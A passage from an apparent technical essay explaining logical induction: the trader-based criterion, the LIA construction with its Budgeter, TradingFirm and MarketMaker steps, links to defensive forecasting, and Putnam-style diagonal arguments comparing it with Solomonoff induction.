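Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sums up the criterion by saying that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. The formal definition measures risk and profit with the same quantity, the trader's net worth in plausible worlds. Add up the trades from day 1 to day n and write W(T₁ + … + T_n) for their total value in a world W. Now collect these values for every day n and every world W that is plausible on day n:

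{ W(T₁ + … + T_n) : n is any day, W is any world plausible on day n }.

The trader *exploits* the market if this set of numbers has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a *logical inductor* over a given deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

In the first of two examples from Garrabrant and colleagues, the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose the deductive process publishes 1+1=2 on day 10. Until then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, so on day 9 the trader's net worth could be as low as −$4.50. On day 10 those worlds stop being plausible, and the trader's ten shares, which cost $5, are worth $10. From then on, its net worth grows by 50 cents a day in every plausible world. The trader exploits the market because its net worth has no upper bound and never falls below −$4.50.

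The second example involves two sentences φ and ψ that the theory cannot prove, although it does prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. At first there may be plausible worlds in which both sentences are false and the trader has lost the full $5. After the process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the sentences is true in every plausible world. The shares are then worth at least $10, so the profit is at least $5, or $15 in worlds where both sentences are true. The process never publishes φ or ψ by itself, so neither share ever pays out. Making this purchase once does not exploit the market, since the profit can't exceed $15, but repeating it every day at the same prices does.

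The second example shows why the definition uses plausible worlds instead of waiting for payments. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that a market which paid only for proved sentences would forecast provability. If a theory can prove neither φ nor "not φ", shares in both would be worthless in such a market, and their prices could not add up to a dollar as probabilities should. In every plausible world, exactly one of φ and "not φ" is true, so one share of each is worth exactly a dollar in total.

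They also object that the framework makes no use of the structure of statements about "all" or "some" numbers. Suppose a trader sells "7 has property F" at 60 cents and buys "some number has property F" at 40 cents. The trader keeps 20 cents and cannot lose, because if 7 has the property, then some number does. Yet until the deductive process outputs the theorem connecting the two sentences, a plausible world may make the first true and the second false, leaving the trader down 80 cents. The objection describes the definition correctly. The delay should be short in this case, since the theorem takes only one logical step, but when the connecting proof is long, a sound position can look risky for a long time.

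The lower bound rules out traders whose profits depend on taking ever larger risks. Suppose a price keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader buys 10 shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. Every round is profitable, but after buying the 1,000 shares the trader has spent $400 and earned only $22 from the earlier rounds, so in a world where the sentence is false its net worth is −$378. The next round takes it thousands of dollars lower. Its possible losses have no limit, so it does not count as exploiting the market. A trader who never holds more than one share makes only 20 cents per round but risks at most 40 cents, and it does exploit the market if the swings continue forever. A logical inductor's price therefore cannot swing this way indefinitely.

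A trader's gains count towards exploitation even if they are only possible. Suppose the theory never refutes φ and the price of φ falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share of φ at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It never spends more than a dollar in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Every day, all its shares are worth a dollar each in some plausible world, so the trader exploits the market even if no share ever pays out.

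### What the criterion limits

The trader that compares φ with "not not φ" illustrates this guarantee. If the price gap on day i is d_i, the trader's net worth after n days is d₁² + d₂² + … + d_n² in every plausible world. This sum is never negative, so the trader never has a net loss. In a logical inductor its gains must therefore be bounded, so the sum of the squared gaps over all days is finite.

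The result resembles the one for M, whose squared errors also have a finite expected sum when the source is computable. The proof for M bounds that sum by K(μ) ln 2, but the logical induction criterion gives no explicit bound. A market could leave a gap of 50 cents open for a billion days, losing $250 million to this trader, and still be a logical inductor.

Dominance is a much more specific condition than the logical induction criterion. It is an inequality between probabilities that keeps M's total logarithmic loss at most K(ν) bits above that of its rival ν at every moment. The logical induction criterion requires only that each efficient trader whose possible losses are bounded also has bounded gains, and the bound may differ from one trader to the next. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) do state an inequality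 between a logical inductor's limit prices and M, but as a theorem rather than as part of the definition.

Many traders make no forecasts at all, so there is often nothing to score the market against. A forecaster can become a trader, though, and the conversion shows how far apart the two kinds of guarantee are. Suppose an efficient program gives a sentence the probability q when its price is p. The corresponding trader buys q − p shares. Let t be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The trader's gain is (q − p)(t − p), which a little algebra turns into

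½ [(p − t)² − (q − t)²] + ½ (q − p)².

So the trader gains at least half the amount by which the market's squared error exceeds the forecaster's. If the trader's possible losses were bounded, the criterion would limit its total gains, and therefore the market's total excess error.

The trader's possible losses on mathematical sentences are often unbounded, because proofs can take a long time to arrive. Suppose the trader deals in a new sentence every day, the price is always 60 cents and the forecast is always 90%. The trader buys 0.3 of a share a day for 18 cents. If the deductive process settles the nth sentence only on day 2ⁿ, it has settled just nine of them by day 1,000. Unless some published theorem connects the other 991, there is a plausible world in which they are all false and the trader has lost more than $175. Because its possible losses keep growing, the trader does not exploit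 the market, however accurate its forecasts are, and the argument for a limit on the market's excess error fails. A more cautious trader could keep its losses bounded by limiting its unsettled purchases, but it would have to skip most of the sentences.

### What polynomial time restricts

An efficiently computable trader must produce its formula for day n in time polynomial in n, but it doesn't have to compute the prices that go into the formula. The market's prices must be computable, but computing them may take more than polynomial time. Traders can still respond to these prices.

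Traders can bet on sentences that are very hard to check. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. On day n, a trader can buy a share in the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". The trader can write this sentence quickly, but checking it may mean running the program for longer than the universe has existed. The deductive process does the checking, so the trader doesn't have to.

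The time limit affects how well a trader can track its own risk. To know how many of its purchases are still unsettled, a trader must determine what the deductive process has published, which may take more than polynomial time. In one of their proofs, Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that spends a limited number of steps each day on this check and treats a purchase as unsettled until the check succeeds. The trader may detect a proof long after it is published. This delay slows its trading but doesn't add to its risk, and the trader can still exploit the market if it earns a fixed profit on each settled share.

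The logical induction criterion covers every efficient trader, so nobody needs to know which one would succeed. A trader's program can contain any finite amount of information, such as the day on which a certain price first comes close to its limit, and this adds only a fixed amount to its running time. The criterion therefore covers a trader that contains the right day by luck. It does not penalize traders for built-in information, whereas in Solomonoff's theory such information counts towards a competing predictor's complexity.

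Traders are limited to polynomial time partly for convenience. A trader often needs to refer to its own earlier trades, and can do so by copying out the formulas for all previous days. This multiplies the running time by roughly n, so it remains polynomial. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) say that this notion of efficiency is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit, such as a running time proportional to n², would give a weaker criterion, which a faster market could satisfy.

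### Experts that know one thing

Suppose φ costs 30 cents and "not φ" costs 40 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 70 cents and be certain to receive a dollar. It does not need to interpret φ or estimate whether it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main differences between their method and Solomonoff's. Their experts, the traders, can be small, each correcting a single kind of mistake in the prices.

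A component of Solomonoff's mixture cannot specialise like this, because it has to forecast every bit. In the earlier example, where every second bit repeats the one before it, a component that predicts the repetition must also forecast the remaining bits, which is where M can go wrong.

A trader can bet on the predictable part of a sequence without assigning probabilities to the rest. Suppose that a computation produces bits in pairs, that the two bits in each pair are always equal, and that the deductive process publishes each pair the day after the market first prices it. Every day the trader buys shares in the sentence that the next two bits are equal. It buys a whole share if the price is below 94 cents, and a fraction that shrinks to zero as the price rises from 94 to 95 cents. It never holds more than one or two unsettled shares, so its risk is small, and it makes at least 5 cents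 on each whole share. If the price were below 94 cents on infinitely many days, its profit would have no limit. In a logical inductor the price must therefore eventually stay above 94 cents, and the same argument works for any threshold below a dollar.

Traders also respond to market prices, which result from everyone's trading. A component ν of Solomonoff's mixture M gives the same forecast whatever M predicts, and the data change only its weight. The trader that compares φ with "not not φ" uses the market prices of both and stops trading when they agree. Other traders can move the price of φ as they learn about φ, and this trader trades again only if the price of "not not φ" doesn't change to match.

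## The algorithm and its limit on each trader's profit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market satisfying the logical induction criterion exists by constructing LIA, a program that turns any deductive process into a logical inductor. For any single trader, one can find prices at which that trader gains nothing. One can also merge a list of traders into a single firm. Prices that keep the firm from gaining then also limit each member's profit, provided that no member can lose an unbounded amount and so offset the others' gains.

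LIA runs three subroutines every day. Budgeter caps what each trader can lose, TradingFirm adds the capped trades together, and MarketMaker finds prices at which the combined trade gains almost nothing. The theorem rules out unlimited profit, and the numbers in its proof also give a dollar limit on each trader's profit.

### Listing the traders

LIA needs a program that lists all efficient traders, but no algorithm can tell in general whether a given program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues get around this by listing pairs of a program and a polynomial p. On day n, LIA runs the program for at most p(n) steps. If the program has produced a valid trading formula by then, that formula is the day's trade. Otherwise the trader does nothing. Every pair therefore defines an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears in the list, paired with a polynomial that bounds its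 running time.

### Budgeter

Adding up the traders' orders would not limit each trader's profit. If one trader gains a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their combined orders gain nothing, so a market that keeps the combined orders from profiting may still let the first trader profit forever.

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. For each plausible world W it calculates A(W), the money the trader has left there, which is b plus the net worth in W of its earlier trades. If the day's order T_n would lose more than A(W) in some plausible world, Budgeter shrinks the whole order. It multiplies T_n by the smallest value, over all worlds W plausible on day n, of

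1 / max(1, −W(T_n)/A(W)).

Suppose the budget is $5 and the trader has bought ten shares of φ at 30 cents. It has $2 left in worlds where φ is false and $12 in worlds where φ is true. It then orders ten shares of another sentence, ψ, at 40 cents. In a plausible world where both sentences are false, the trader would lose $4 on this order but has only $2 left, so Budgeter halves the order to five shares. If the trader instead sold its ten shares of φ at 40 cents, Budgeter would not change the order. The sale loses $6 in worlds where φ is true, but the trader has $12 there, and it gains $4 in the others. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe the rule as accepting a trade only if it is within budget in every plausible world.

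Once Budgeter shrinks an order, it cancels all of the trader's later ones. It calculates what the trader would be worth without any shrinking, and stops the trader once that value reaches −b in some plausible world. In the example, the full order for ψ would have left the trader at −$7 in the worst case, so Budgeter cancels its orders from the next day on, even if the deductive process later publishes both φ and ψ. A sound strategy whose proofs arrive slowly can therefore be stopped at a small budget but keep trading at a larger one.

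All this takes a finite amount of calculation, because Budgeter only has to test each possible truth assignment to the sentences the trader has traded against the finite list D_n. Earlier prices are already known numbers, so the day's prices enter only through T_n. The shrunken order is still a continuous function of the day's prices, as MarketMaker requires.

Budgeter, given a budget b, keeps a trader's net worth from falling below −b in any plausible world. It doesn't change a trader whose net worth would never have reached −b. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so some whole-number budget leaves it unchanged, and it still exploits the market.

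### TradingFirm

Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a trader needs, so the firm includes every trader at every budget. Its order on day n is

F_n = Σ 2^(−k−b) · B_n(k, b), summed over k = 1, …, n and b = 1, 2, 3, …,

where B_n(k, b) is the order of trader number k with a budget of b dollars. Trader k joins on day k, so the firm has only n traders to run on day n. By joining late, a trader misses the results of k − 1 days. That is a fixed amount, and losing it cannot make an unlimited profit limited.

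The sum runs over infinitely many budgets, but LIA can calculate it. Because prices lie between 0 and 1, LIA can use a trader's formulas to compute a number C larger than any loss the trader could have had by day n. Budgets above C leave the trader unchanged, and their weights add up to 2^(−k−C), so LIA can replace all their terms with a single one.

The firm does worst if all its members lose their whole budgets at once. The loss is then

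Σ 2^(−k−b) · b = (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) · (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 1 · 2 = 2.

Whatever its members do, the firm is never more than $2 down in any plausible world.

The firm runs a version of each trader for every budget, which also makes a trader's influence shrink as it loses. Trader k has a total weight of 2^(−k) when it joins. When its possible loss reaches $1, the version with a one-dollar budget stops and half the weight remains. At $2 a quarter remains, and so on. Solomonoff's mixture M behaves similarly, since each bit of logarithmic loss halves a component's weight. But a component of M can regain its share of the total when other components do worse, whereas the reduction in LIA is permanent. A profitable trader in LIA gains no weight, although it can place larger orders.

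Published theorems affect the prices only through this process, because MarketMaker does not use the deductive process. Suppose that D_n already contains "1+1=2", that one trader buys the sentence every day and another sells it, and that their orders cancel at 50 cents. The seller loses 50 cents a day in every plausible world, so its weight halves every two days. The buyer makes money and keeps its weight. The firm soon has a net order to buy, so MarketMaker has to raise the price.

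The firm is not an efficient trader, since the number of truth assignments Budgeter may have to check grows exponentially with the number of sentences. The algorithm still works, because MarketMaker can handle any trader whose formulas a program can compute.

### MarketMaker

TradingFirm passes MarketMaker one formula for its order as a function of the day's prices. MarketMaker then searches for prices at which this order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

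Suppose the firm trades only one sentence, and that its demand at price p is 1.2 − 2p shares. The proof uses a rule for adjusting the price, which adds the demand to the price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

new price = max(0, min(1, p + demand)).

At 90 cents the firm sells 0.6 of a share, so the rule lowers the price to 30 cents. At 20 cents the firm buys 0.8 of a share, so the rule raises the price to $1. At 60 cents the firm's demand is zero, so the price stays there and the firm gains nothing.

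Garrabrant and colleagues concede that adding a number of shares to a price is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly would often fail to find the right price. Starting from 20 cents, it alternates between $1 and 20 cents forever. But the proof only requires that there be a price the rule leaves unchanged.

If the firm buys at every price, the rule leaves only a price of $1 unchanged, and if the firm sells at every price, it leaves only a price of $0 unchanged. The firm cannot profit by buying at $1 or selling at $0.

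When the firm trades several sentences, the rule adjusts each price by the firm's demand for that sentence. The combined adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so none of its trades can make a profit in any world, plausible or not.

Brouwer's theorem proves that the prices exist but doesn't show how to find them. They may also be irrational, and a market must list rational prices. For example, if demand is 1 − 2p², it is zero only at p = 1/√2. MarketMaker therefore allows the firm a small gain. It tries lists of rational prices one by one, calculates the firm's gain under every truth assignment to the sentences in the firm's formula, and stops at the first list where no gain exceeds 2^(−n).

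On day 10 the tolerance is about a tenth of a cent. At a price of 70 cents, the firm in this example buys 0.02 of a share and could gain 0.6 cents, which exceeds the tolerance. At 70.7 cents it buys about 0.0003 of a share and could gain less than a hundredth of a cent, so MarketMaker can accept that price. The search always ends because the gain varies continuously with the prices, so every list close enough to the unchanged one passes the test, and some of those lists contain only rational numbers.

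### Defensive forecasting

When MarketMaker has only one sentence to price, its task is one that statisticians had already solved about a decade earlier. In 2005 Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, described a game between three players, Skeptic, Forecaster and Reality. In each round Skeptic announces a continuous function S, which gives the number of shares Skeptic will buy at each possible forecast. Forecaster sees S and announces a probability p. Reality then announces an outcome y, which is 0 or 1, and Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p).

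Forecaster can prevent this capital from ever rising by choosing its forecast the way MarketMaker does. It chooses a forecast at which S is zero, or, if there is none, 1 when S is always positive and 0 when S is always negative. In their experiments, Vovk and colleagues find the zero by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, which is much faster than LIA's search.

This result turns a test of forecasts into a method of forecasting. One designs a betting strategy that makes a lot of money if the forecasts are badly calibrated, for instance if it rains on half the days that had a 30% forecast. Forecaster then chooses forecasts that keep the strategy from making money. Vovk and colleagues tried a simplified version of this on 1,000 random bits, and its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule. When they added 1,000 zeros, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. When 1,000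 ones followed, the forecasts rose but stayed around 1/2 for a while.

Continuity matters here for the same reason as in LIA. Philip Dawid constructed a sequence in which the next bit is 1 exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, much like a sentence that refers to its own price. The defensive forecasts approach 1/2 on this sequence. Each forecast is still on the wrong side of 1/2, but a continuous betting strategy cannot distinguish sharply between forecasts just below 1/2 and those just above it.

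Later work brought the method closer to LIA. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) allows experts whose advice depends continuously on the forecast, as a trader's orders depend on the price. Vovk traces the method partly to work by Leonid Levin and Péter Gács on neutral measures. *Predictions as statements and decisions* uses a lemma of Levin's to produce forecasts that are ideal by any given test of randomness. A survey, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), presents such forecasts as correcting past mistakes without any insight into the future.

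In the 2005 game, Reality settles every bet at the end of the round. LIA has to price many sentences together, and a proof may arrive late or never, so Budgeter measures risk across plausible worlds. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applies LIA's construction to predicting observations again, with gamblers betting against a forecaster who assigns probabilities to whole infinite sequences. Kosoy notes that defensive forecasting had used similar ideas in a simpler setting.

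### The limit in dollars

MarketMaker allows the firm to gain at most 2^(−n) on day n. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1, the firm's total gain by any day is less than $1 in every world.

Now take trader k with a budget of b dollars, and let G be its net worth on some day in some plausible world. The firm's net worth is 2^(−k−b) · G plus the contributions of all its other members, which come to at least −2. Therefore

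2^(−k−b) · G − 2 < 1, so G < 3 · 2^(k+b).

For trader number 3 with a budget of $2, the limit is $96. The inequality also completes the proof that LIA is a logical inductor. If an efficient trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted versions would gain without limit, which the inequality rules out.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the inequality only for that conclusion, and their constants can be improved. A trader that never reaches −b makes the same trades at budget b and at every larger budget. These versions have a total weight of 2^(1−k−b), twice the weight of the version with budget b alone. Counting all of them halves the limit, to $48 in the example.

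The limit on trader k's profit applies only to trades from day k onwards. Trader number 1,000 does not influence the prices for the first 999 days, and the proof does not limit what it could have earned in that time.

M's dominance inequality also comes from keeping one term of a weighted sum, but the dropped terms in that sum are never negative. The 2 in the bound on each trader's profit is there because the terms dropped from the firm's net worth can be losses. Without Budgeter, those losses would have no lower bound.

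M's constant 2^(−K(ν)) bounds a ratio of probabilities, so a factor of 2²⁰ adds only 20 bits to M's logarithmic loss. LIA's weight 2^(−k−b) bounds a trader's total profit, which accumulates from day to day, and no logarithm reduces the limit. A weight of 2^(−20) allows a profit of up to about $3.1 million, or about 63 million successful trades at a profit of 5 cents each.

### Position in the list or length of the program

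The two exponents also measure different things, since K(ν) is the length of a program and k is a trader's position in a list. Suppose we write each trader's program and polynomial as one string of bits and list the strings from shortest to longest. More than a million strings are shorter than 20 bits, so a trader with a 20-bit description has a position above one million. LIA gives that trader a weight below 2^(−1,000,000), and the limit on its profit has more than 300,000 digits. M, by contrast, gives a predictor with a 20-bit program a weight of about one in a million.

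Garrabrant and colleagues do not fix the order of the list, and they note that LIA's running time depends heavily on it. Moving a trader to the front would reduce the limit on its profit to $12 for a $1 budget but push other traders back.

The trouble arises because the weights fall faster along the list than the proof requires. Kosoy's general conditions are that the budgets, each multiplied by its weight, have a finite sum, and that the gamblers' weighted worst losses do too. Kosoy gives the jth gambler a weight of 1/j² and a budget of b a weight of 1/b³, which makes the worst total loss π⁴/36, or about 2.7.

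Kosoy's forecaster allows the combined gamblers no gain, so the calculation used for LIA gives a profit limit of about 2.7 · j² · b³ for the gambler at position j with budget b. A gambler at position 2²⁰ with a budget of $1 can make at most about $3 trillion. This limit is still enormous, but it has 13 digits, compared with more than 300,000 for LIA's.

Weights based on a self-delimiting code come closer to those of M. One such code puts the length of each description in front of it, with every binary digit of the length written twice, followed by 01 to mark the end. For a 20-bit description this adds 12 bits, so the code word has L = 32 bits. If the trader's weight is 2^(−L), its profit limit is 3 · 2^(L+b), or about $26 billion for a budget of $1. The advantage over Kosoy's weights grows with the length of the description. For a description of 1,000 bits, the code word contributes 1,022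 to the exponent, whereas Kosoy's weights of 1/j² contribute roughly 2,000.

The proof still requires that the firm's possible loss be bounded and that the firm have only finitely many members each day. No code word is the beginning of another, so the weights 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, as M's do, and the firm can still lose no more than $2. To keep the number of members finite, a trader with an L-bit code word can join on day L. The trader with the 32-bit code word then joins on day 32 instead of waiting more than a million days. This makes the algorithm much slower, because the number of traders can double every day.

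LIA must also be able to calculate the weights, which rules out 2^(−K) because K is uncomputable. This weakens the profit limit less than it may seem to, because a trader appears in the list once for every pair of program and polynomial that generates it, and the limit for each entry applies to the trader. The entry with the shortest code word gives the lowest limit, which holds even if that entry is never identified. MarketMaker needs no change, since it accepts any computable mixture of the traders' formulas.

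### Logical inductors without this limit

The limit 3 · 2^(k+b) holds for LIA but does not follow from the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days produces another logical inductor. If a trader exploited the altered market, a copy with the trader's trades on the altered days written into its program would exploit the original market, because the copy's net worth there would differ from the trader's net worth in the altered market by no more than a fixed amount.

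Suppose we alter LIA by setting the price of "1+1=2" to zero for the 1,000 days after the deductive process publishes it. A trader that buys one share a day from then on gains $1,000 by the end of that period, and its later purchases cannot lose money because the price never exceeds a dollar. If this is trader number 3, its profit limit in LIA for a budget of $2 is $96. The trader exceeds that limit in the altered market, which still satisfies the logical induction criterion. Keeping the price at zero for a longer finite period would let the trader exceed any other limit chosen in advance.

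## Why no computable method beats every computable rival

M competes with every computable predictor, but no program can calculate its predictions exactly. LIA is a program, but it competes only with traders that run in polynomial time. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument showing that no computable method of prediction can compete with every computable predictor. Nearly the same argument shows that no computable market can compete with every computable trader.

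### Putnam's sequence

Putnam was criticising the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted rules for calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018), Carnap thought that a machine could often calculate this degree of support, but that no machine could invent new theories. Putnam required such a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern in the data. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method can meet both conditions.

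For any computable predictor, there is a computable infinite sequence of bits on which its error is at least 1/2 at every step. A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor on the bits so far, calculating its probabilities for the next bit, and outputting the less likely bit, or 0 if the two are equally likely. The predictor therefore never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2.

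Laplace's rule, which assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to a 1 after h ones in n bits, is easy to defeat by always choosing the bit it considers less likely, with ties going to 0. Its first forecast is 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The probability of a 1 then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. The forecast then returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 0. The resulting sequence, 010101…, is easy to predict, yet Laplace's rule incurs at least one bit of logarithmic loss on every symbol.

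It follows that a predictor with finite total error on every computable sequence cannot be computable. M is such a predictor.

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) proves the stronger result that no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures. If a computable semimeasure ρ did, it would give every string a positive probability, since a fair coin does, so its next-bit probabilities would always be defined and computable. A program can calculate these probabilities only to a chosen accuracy and might never find out which of two nearly equal ones is smaller. The proof therefore compares approximations. If each is within 0.1 of the true value, the bit with the smaller approximation has a true probability of at most 0.6.

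ρ gives the first n bits of the sequence chosen this way a probability of at most 0.6ⁿ. The measure that puts all its probability on this sequence is computable and gives the same bits probability 1. After 100 bits, ρ's probability is already below 10⁻²², and it keeps shrinking toward zero, so no fixed positive fraction can satisfy the definition of dominance.

### The same argument with money

Putnam's sequence has a counterpart in arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues use Gödel's technique for writing sentences that refer to themselves to define, for each day n, a sentence χ_n that is equivalent to "the price of χ_n on day n is below 50 cents". So χ_n is true if the market prices it at 30 cents that day, and false if the price is 60 cents.

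Because the market is computable, a trader with unlimited computing time can run the market's own program on day n to find the price of χ_n. If the price is below 50 cents, the trader buys one share, which will be worth a dollar. Otherwise it sells one share, which will be worth nothing. It makes at least 50 cents either way.

The profit is certain, but it may not appear in every plausible world until the deductive process settles χ_n. This eventually happens, because a theory such as Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any finished calculation. Until then, some plausible worlds may give the sentence the wrong truth value, and in those worlds the trader loses at most 50 cents on this trade. The trader waits for each sentence to be settled before betting on another, so its net worth never falls below −50 cents, and after k settled bets it has made at least k/2 dollars. It therefore exploits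 the market, so no computable market can resist all computable traders.

This trader meets the requirement that traders use continuous functions of the prices. It calculates the price before writing its order, so its coefficient can be the constant 1 or −1, and a constant is a continuous function.

This is Putnam's construction again. The nth bit is 1 if χ_n is true and 0 if it is false, and the price of χ_n serves as the forecast probability that the bit is 1. Each bit takes the value to which the market gave the lower probability, with ties going to 0.

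### What each theory gives up

In Solomonoff's theory, the rivals are still all the computable predictors, but the predictor M is not itself computable. M is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate its values from below with estimates that never decrease. However, a forecaster needs the probability that the next bit is 1 after the string x, which is M(x1)/M(x). As the estimates of the numerator and denominator rise, the estimate of this ratio can rise or fall.

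Sterkenburg shows by another diagonal construction that no program can approximate M's next-bit probabilities from below. Suppose one could. Then we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the approximations show that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, writing a 0 there instead, and repeating. Each run of 1s must end, because M would eventually learn to predict 1s if the run continued forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but M is badly wrong on it infinitely often, which contradicts the limit on M's total error.

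M's predictions are only *limit-computable*. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but they may rise and fall on the way, and nothing indicates how close they are. Accepting all limit-computable methods as legitimate would not help either. Hutter shows that a function is limit-computable exactly when a program could calculate it to any accuracy using an oracle that decides whether any given program halts. Putnam's argument also applies to programs with such an oracle, so no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

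The construction also works against M itself, if each bit chosen is the one to which M gives the lower probability. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes a deterministic sequence of this kind that defeats a universal predictor. This result does not contradict the theorem about M's errors, because the sequence is uncomputable.

Logical induction stays computable and admits only polynomial-time traders. LIA needs the traders' formulas before it can set the day's prices. Without the time limit, the trader that bets on χ_n would run a copy of LIA to find the price, that copy would need the trader's formula, and neither calculation would end.

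Computability also rules out coherent prices. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no computable function can both give every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1 and add up the probabilities of incompatible sentences correctly. Given such a function, a program could go through all sentences in order and accept either φ or "not φ" each time, keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far positive. At least one of the two choices always works, and a sufficiently accurate calculation finds one that does. The program would therefore decide every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms, which is impossible by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

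Each day's price list in a market is a computable function, so a logical inductor's prices are not fully coherent on any day. Its limit prices can be fully coherent because they need not be computable. Mercier and colleagues construct limit-computable probabilities that satisfy both conditions, but consider them useless to a finite reasoner, who never learns how far off the current estimate is. The same objection applies to M's predictions.

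### How a logical inductor prices the sentence

An efficient trader can easily write down χ_n but doesn't have time to calculate its price in advance. If a program could calculate the prices of a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic in polynomial time, the trader described above would be efficient and would exploit that inductor. So every logical inductor over Peano arithmetic must take more than polynomial time to price some sentences. LIA is also slow for other reasons.

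The efficient trader can still make its order depend on the price, through a continuous formula. Suppose the price of χ_n were below 49 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy at those prices, reducing its order continuously to zero as the price rises to 49.5 cents, and hold at most one unsettled share at a time. Whenever it buys, the price is below 50 cents, so χ_n is true and each share earns more than 50 cents. The trader would therefore exploit the market. If the price were above 51 cents on infinitely many days, a matching trader could exploit the market by selling. The price must therefore eventually stay between 49 and 51 cents, and the same reasoning works for any narrower band around 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove in this way that the price of χ_n on day n converges to 50 cents.

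Even as the price converges to 50 cents, someone who knows it exactly can tell whether χ_n is true, since χ_n is true at 49.99 cents and false at 50.01. But the ramp trader from the earlier example, which buys one share at 49 cents and sells one at 51, buys only a hundredth of a share at 49.99 cents. It makes half a cent, while the trader with unlimited time would make 50 cents. The closer the price is to 50 cents, the less a trader using any fixed continuous formula can earn from it.

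The same result holds for thresholds other than 50. If the sentence is "my price on day n is below 80 cents", the price converges to 80 cents, and the share of these sentences that are true, counted from the first day, keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to a person whose friend will scan their brain at 10 o'clock tomorrow to see whether they give this claim a probability below 80%. The claim becomes false if the person grows too confident in it and true if they doubt it too much, so they end up so close to 80% that they cannot tell what the scan will show.

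Putnam's argument therefore applies to a logical inductor too. Its error on χ_n is close to 1/2 every day, so its total error on these sentences is infinite. It still satisfies the logical induction criterion because no efficient trader can make unlimited money from those errors.

M would predict the same facts far better. The truth values of the χ_n for LIA form a computable sequence, since a program can run LIA and compare each price with 50 cents. If the source that always predicts this sequence correctly has a complexity of 5,000 bits, M gives the correct value a probability of 1/2 or less at most 5,000 times.

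### Is computability the real difference?

Critics argue that Solomonoff induction and logical induction each have computable and uncomputable versions, depending on which rivals one allows. They therefore reject the the simple summary of these results, that Solomonoff's method is uncomputable and logical induction is computable.

A *time-bounded mixture* is a computable relative of M. It combines forecasts from all programs, with program i joining at step i with weight 2^(−i). At step n, each program that has joined gets n² computation steps to produce a probability for the next bit. The mixture uses 1/2 for any program that fails or has not yet joined. The proof of dominance still works, so if program i always answers in time, the mixture's logarithmic loss on any sequence exceeds that of program i by less than 2i bits.

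Putnam's sequence still defeats this mixture, but the program that predicts the sequence is no longer one of the rivals. To predict the 100th bit, the program must recompute the whole mixture up to that point, which takes about 25 million steps, and the limit there is 10,000.

LIA's traders no longer need a time limit if LIA has an oracle that determines whether a trader's program will finish on a given day. LIA can then wait for every program that will finish and ignore the others. The rest of the construction stays the same, and the resulting market resists every computable trader. By the argument from χ_n, this market is uncomputable.

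| Rivals | Predicting bits | Pricing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All computable ones | M, uncomputable | LIA with an oracle, uncomputable |
| Those within a time limit | Time-bounded mixture, computable | LIA, computable |

A market with no time limit on its traders would still not bring every price to its final value on the first day, for two reasons. Traders could be slow programs, but they would still have to be computable, and no program can decide every mathematical sentence. Even a trader who knew every answer would begin with a limited budget and a small weight. Because the criterion forbids only unlimited profit, such a trader would correct the prices gradually, making money as it did so.

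I can't find a reading of the summary that is true of the two theories in general. LIA is computable and M is not, but that is because Solomonoff's theory and the 2016 paper use different classes of rivals.

Time-bounded mixtures do not give a computer M's guarantee. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two replies from supporters of Solomonoff's method are incompatible. Supporters often answer the objection that M is uncomputable by saying that it can be approximated. They answer the objection that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine by saying that all versions converge to the same predictions. But any computable approximation fails on some computable sequence, so two approximations based on different machines need not converge to the same predictions.

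Sterkenburg adds that "approximate M" is very weak advice. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that imitates only that predictor within a given time limit, and the predictor then counts as an approximation to M. This is a fair criticism of M as a guide to practice, but it doesn't affect the regret bound of a particular time-bounded mixture, which holds against a specific list of programs.

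### Forecasters that may skip a bit

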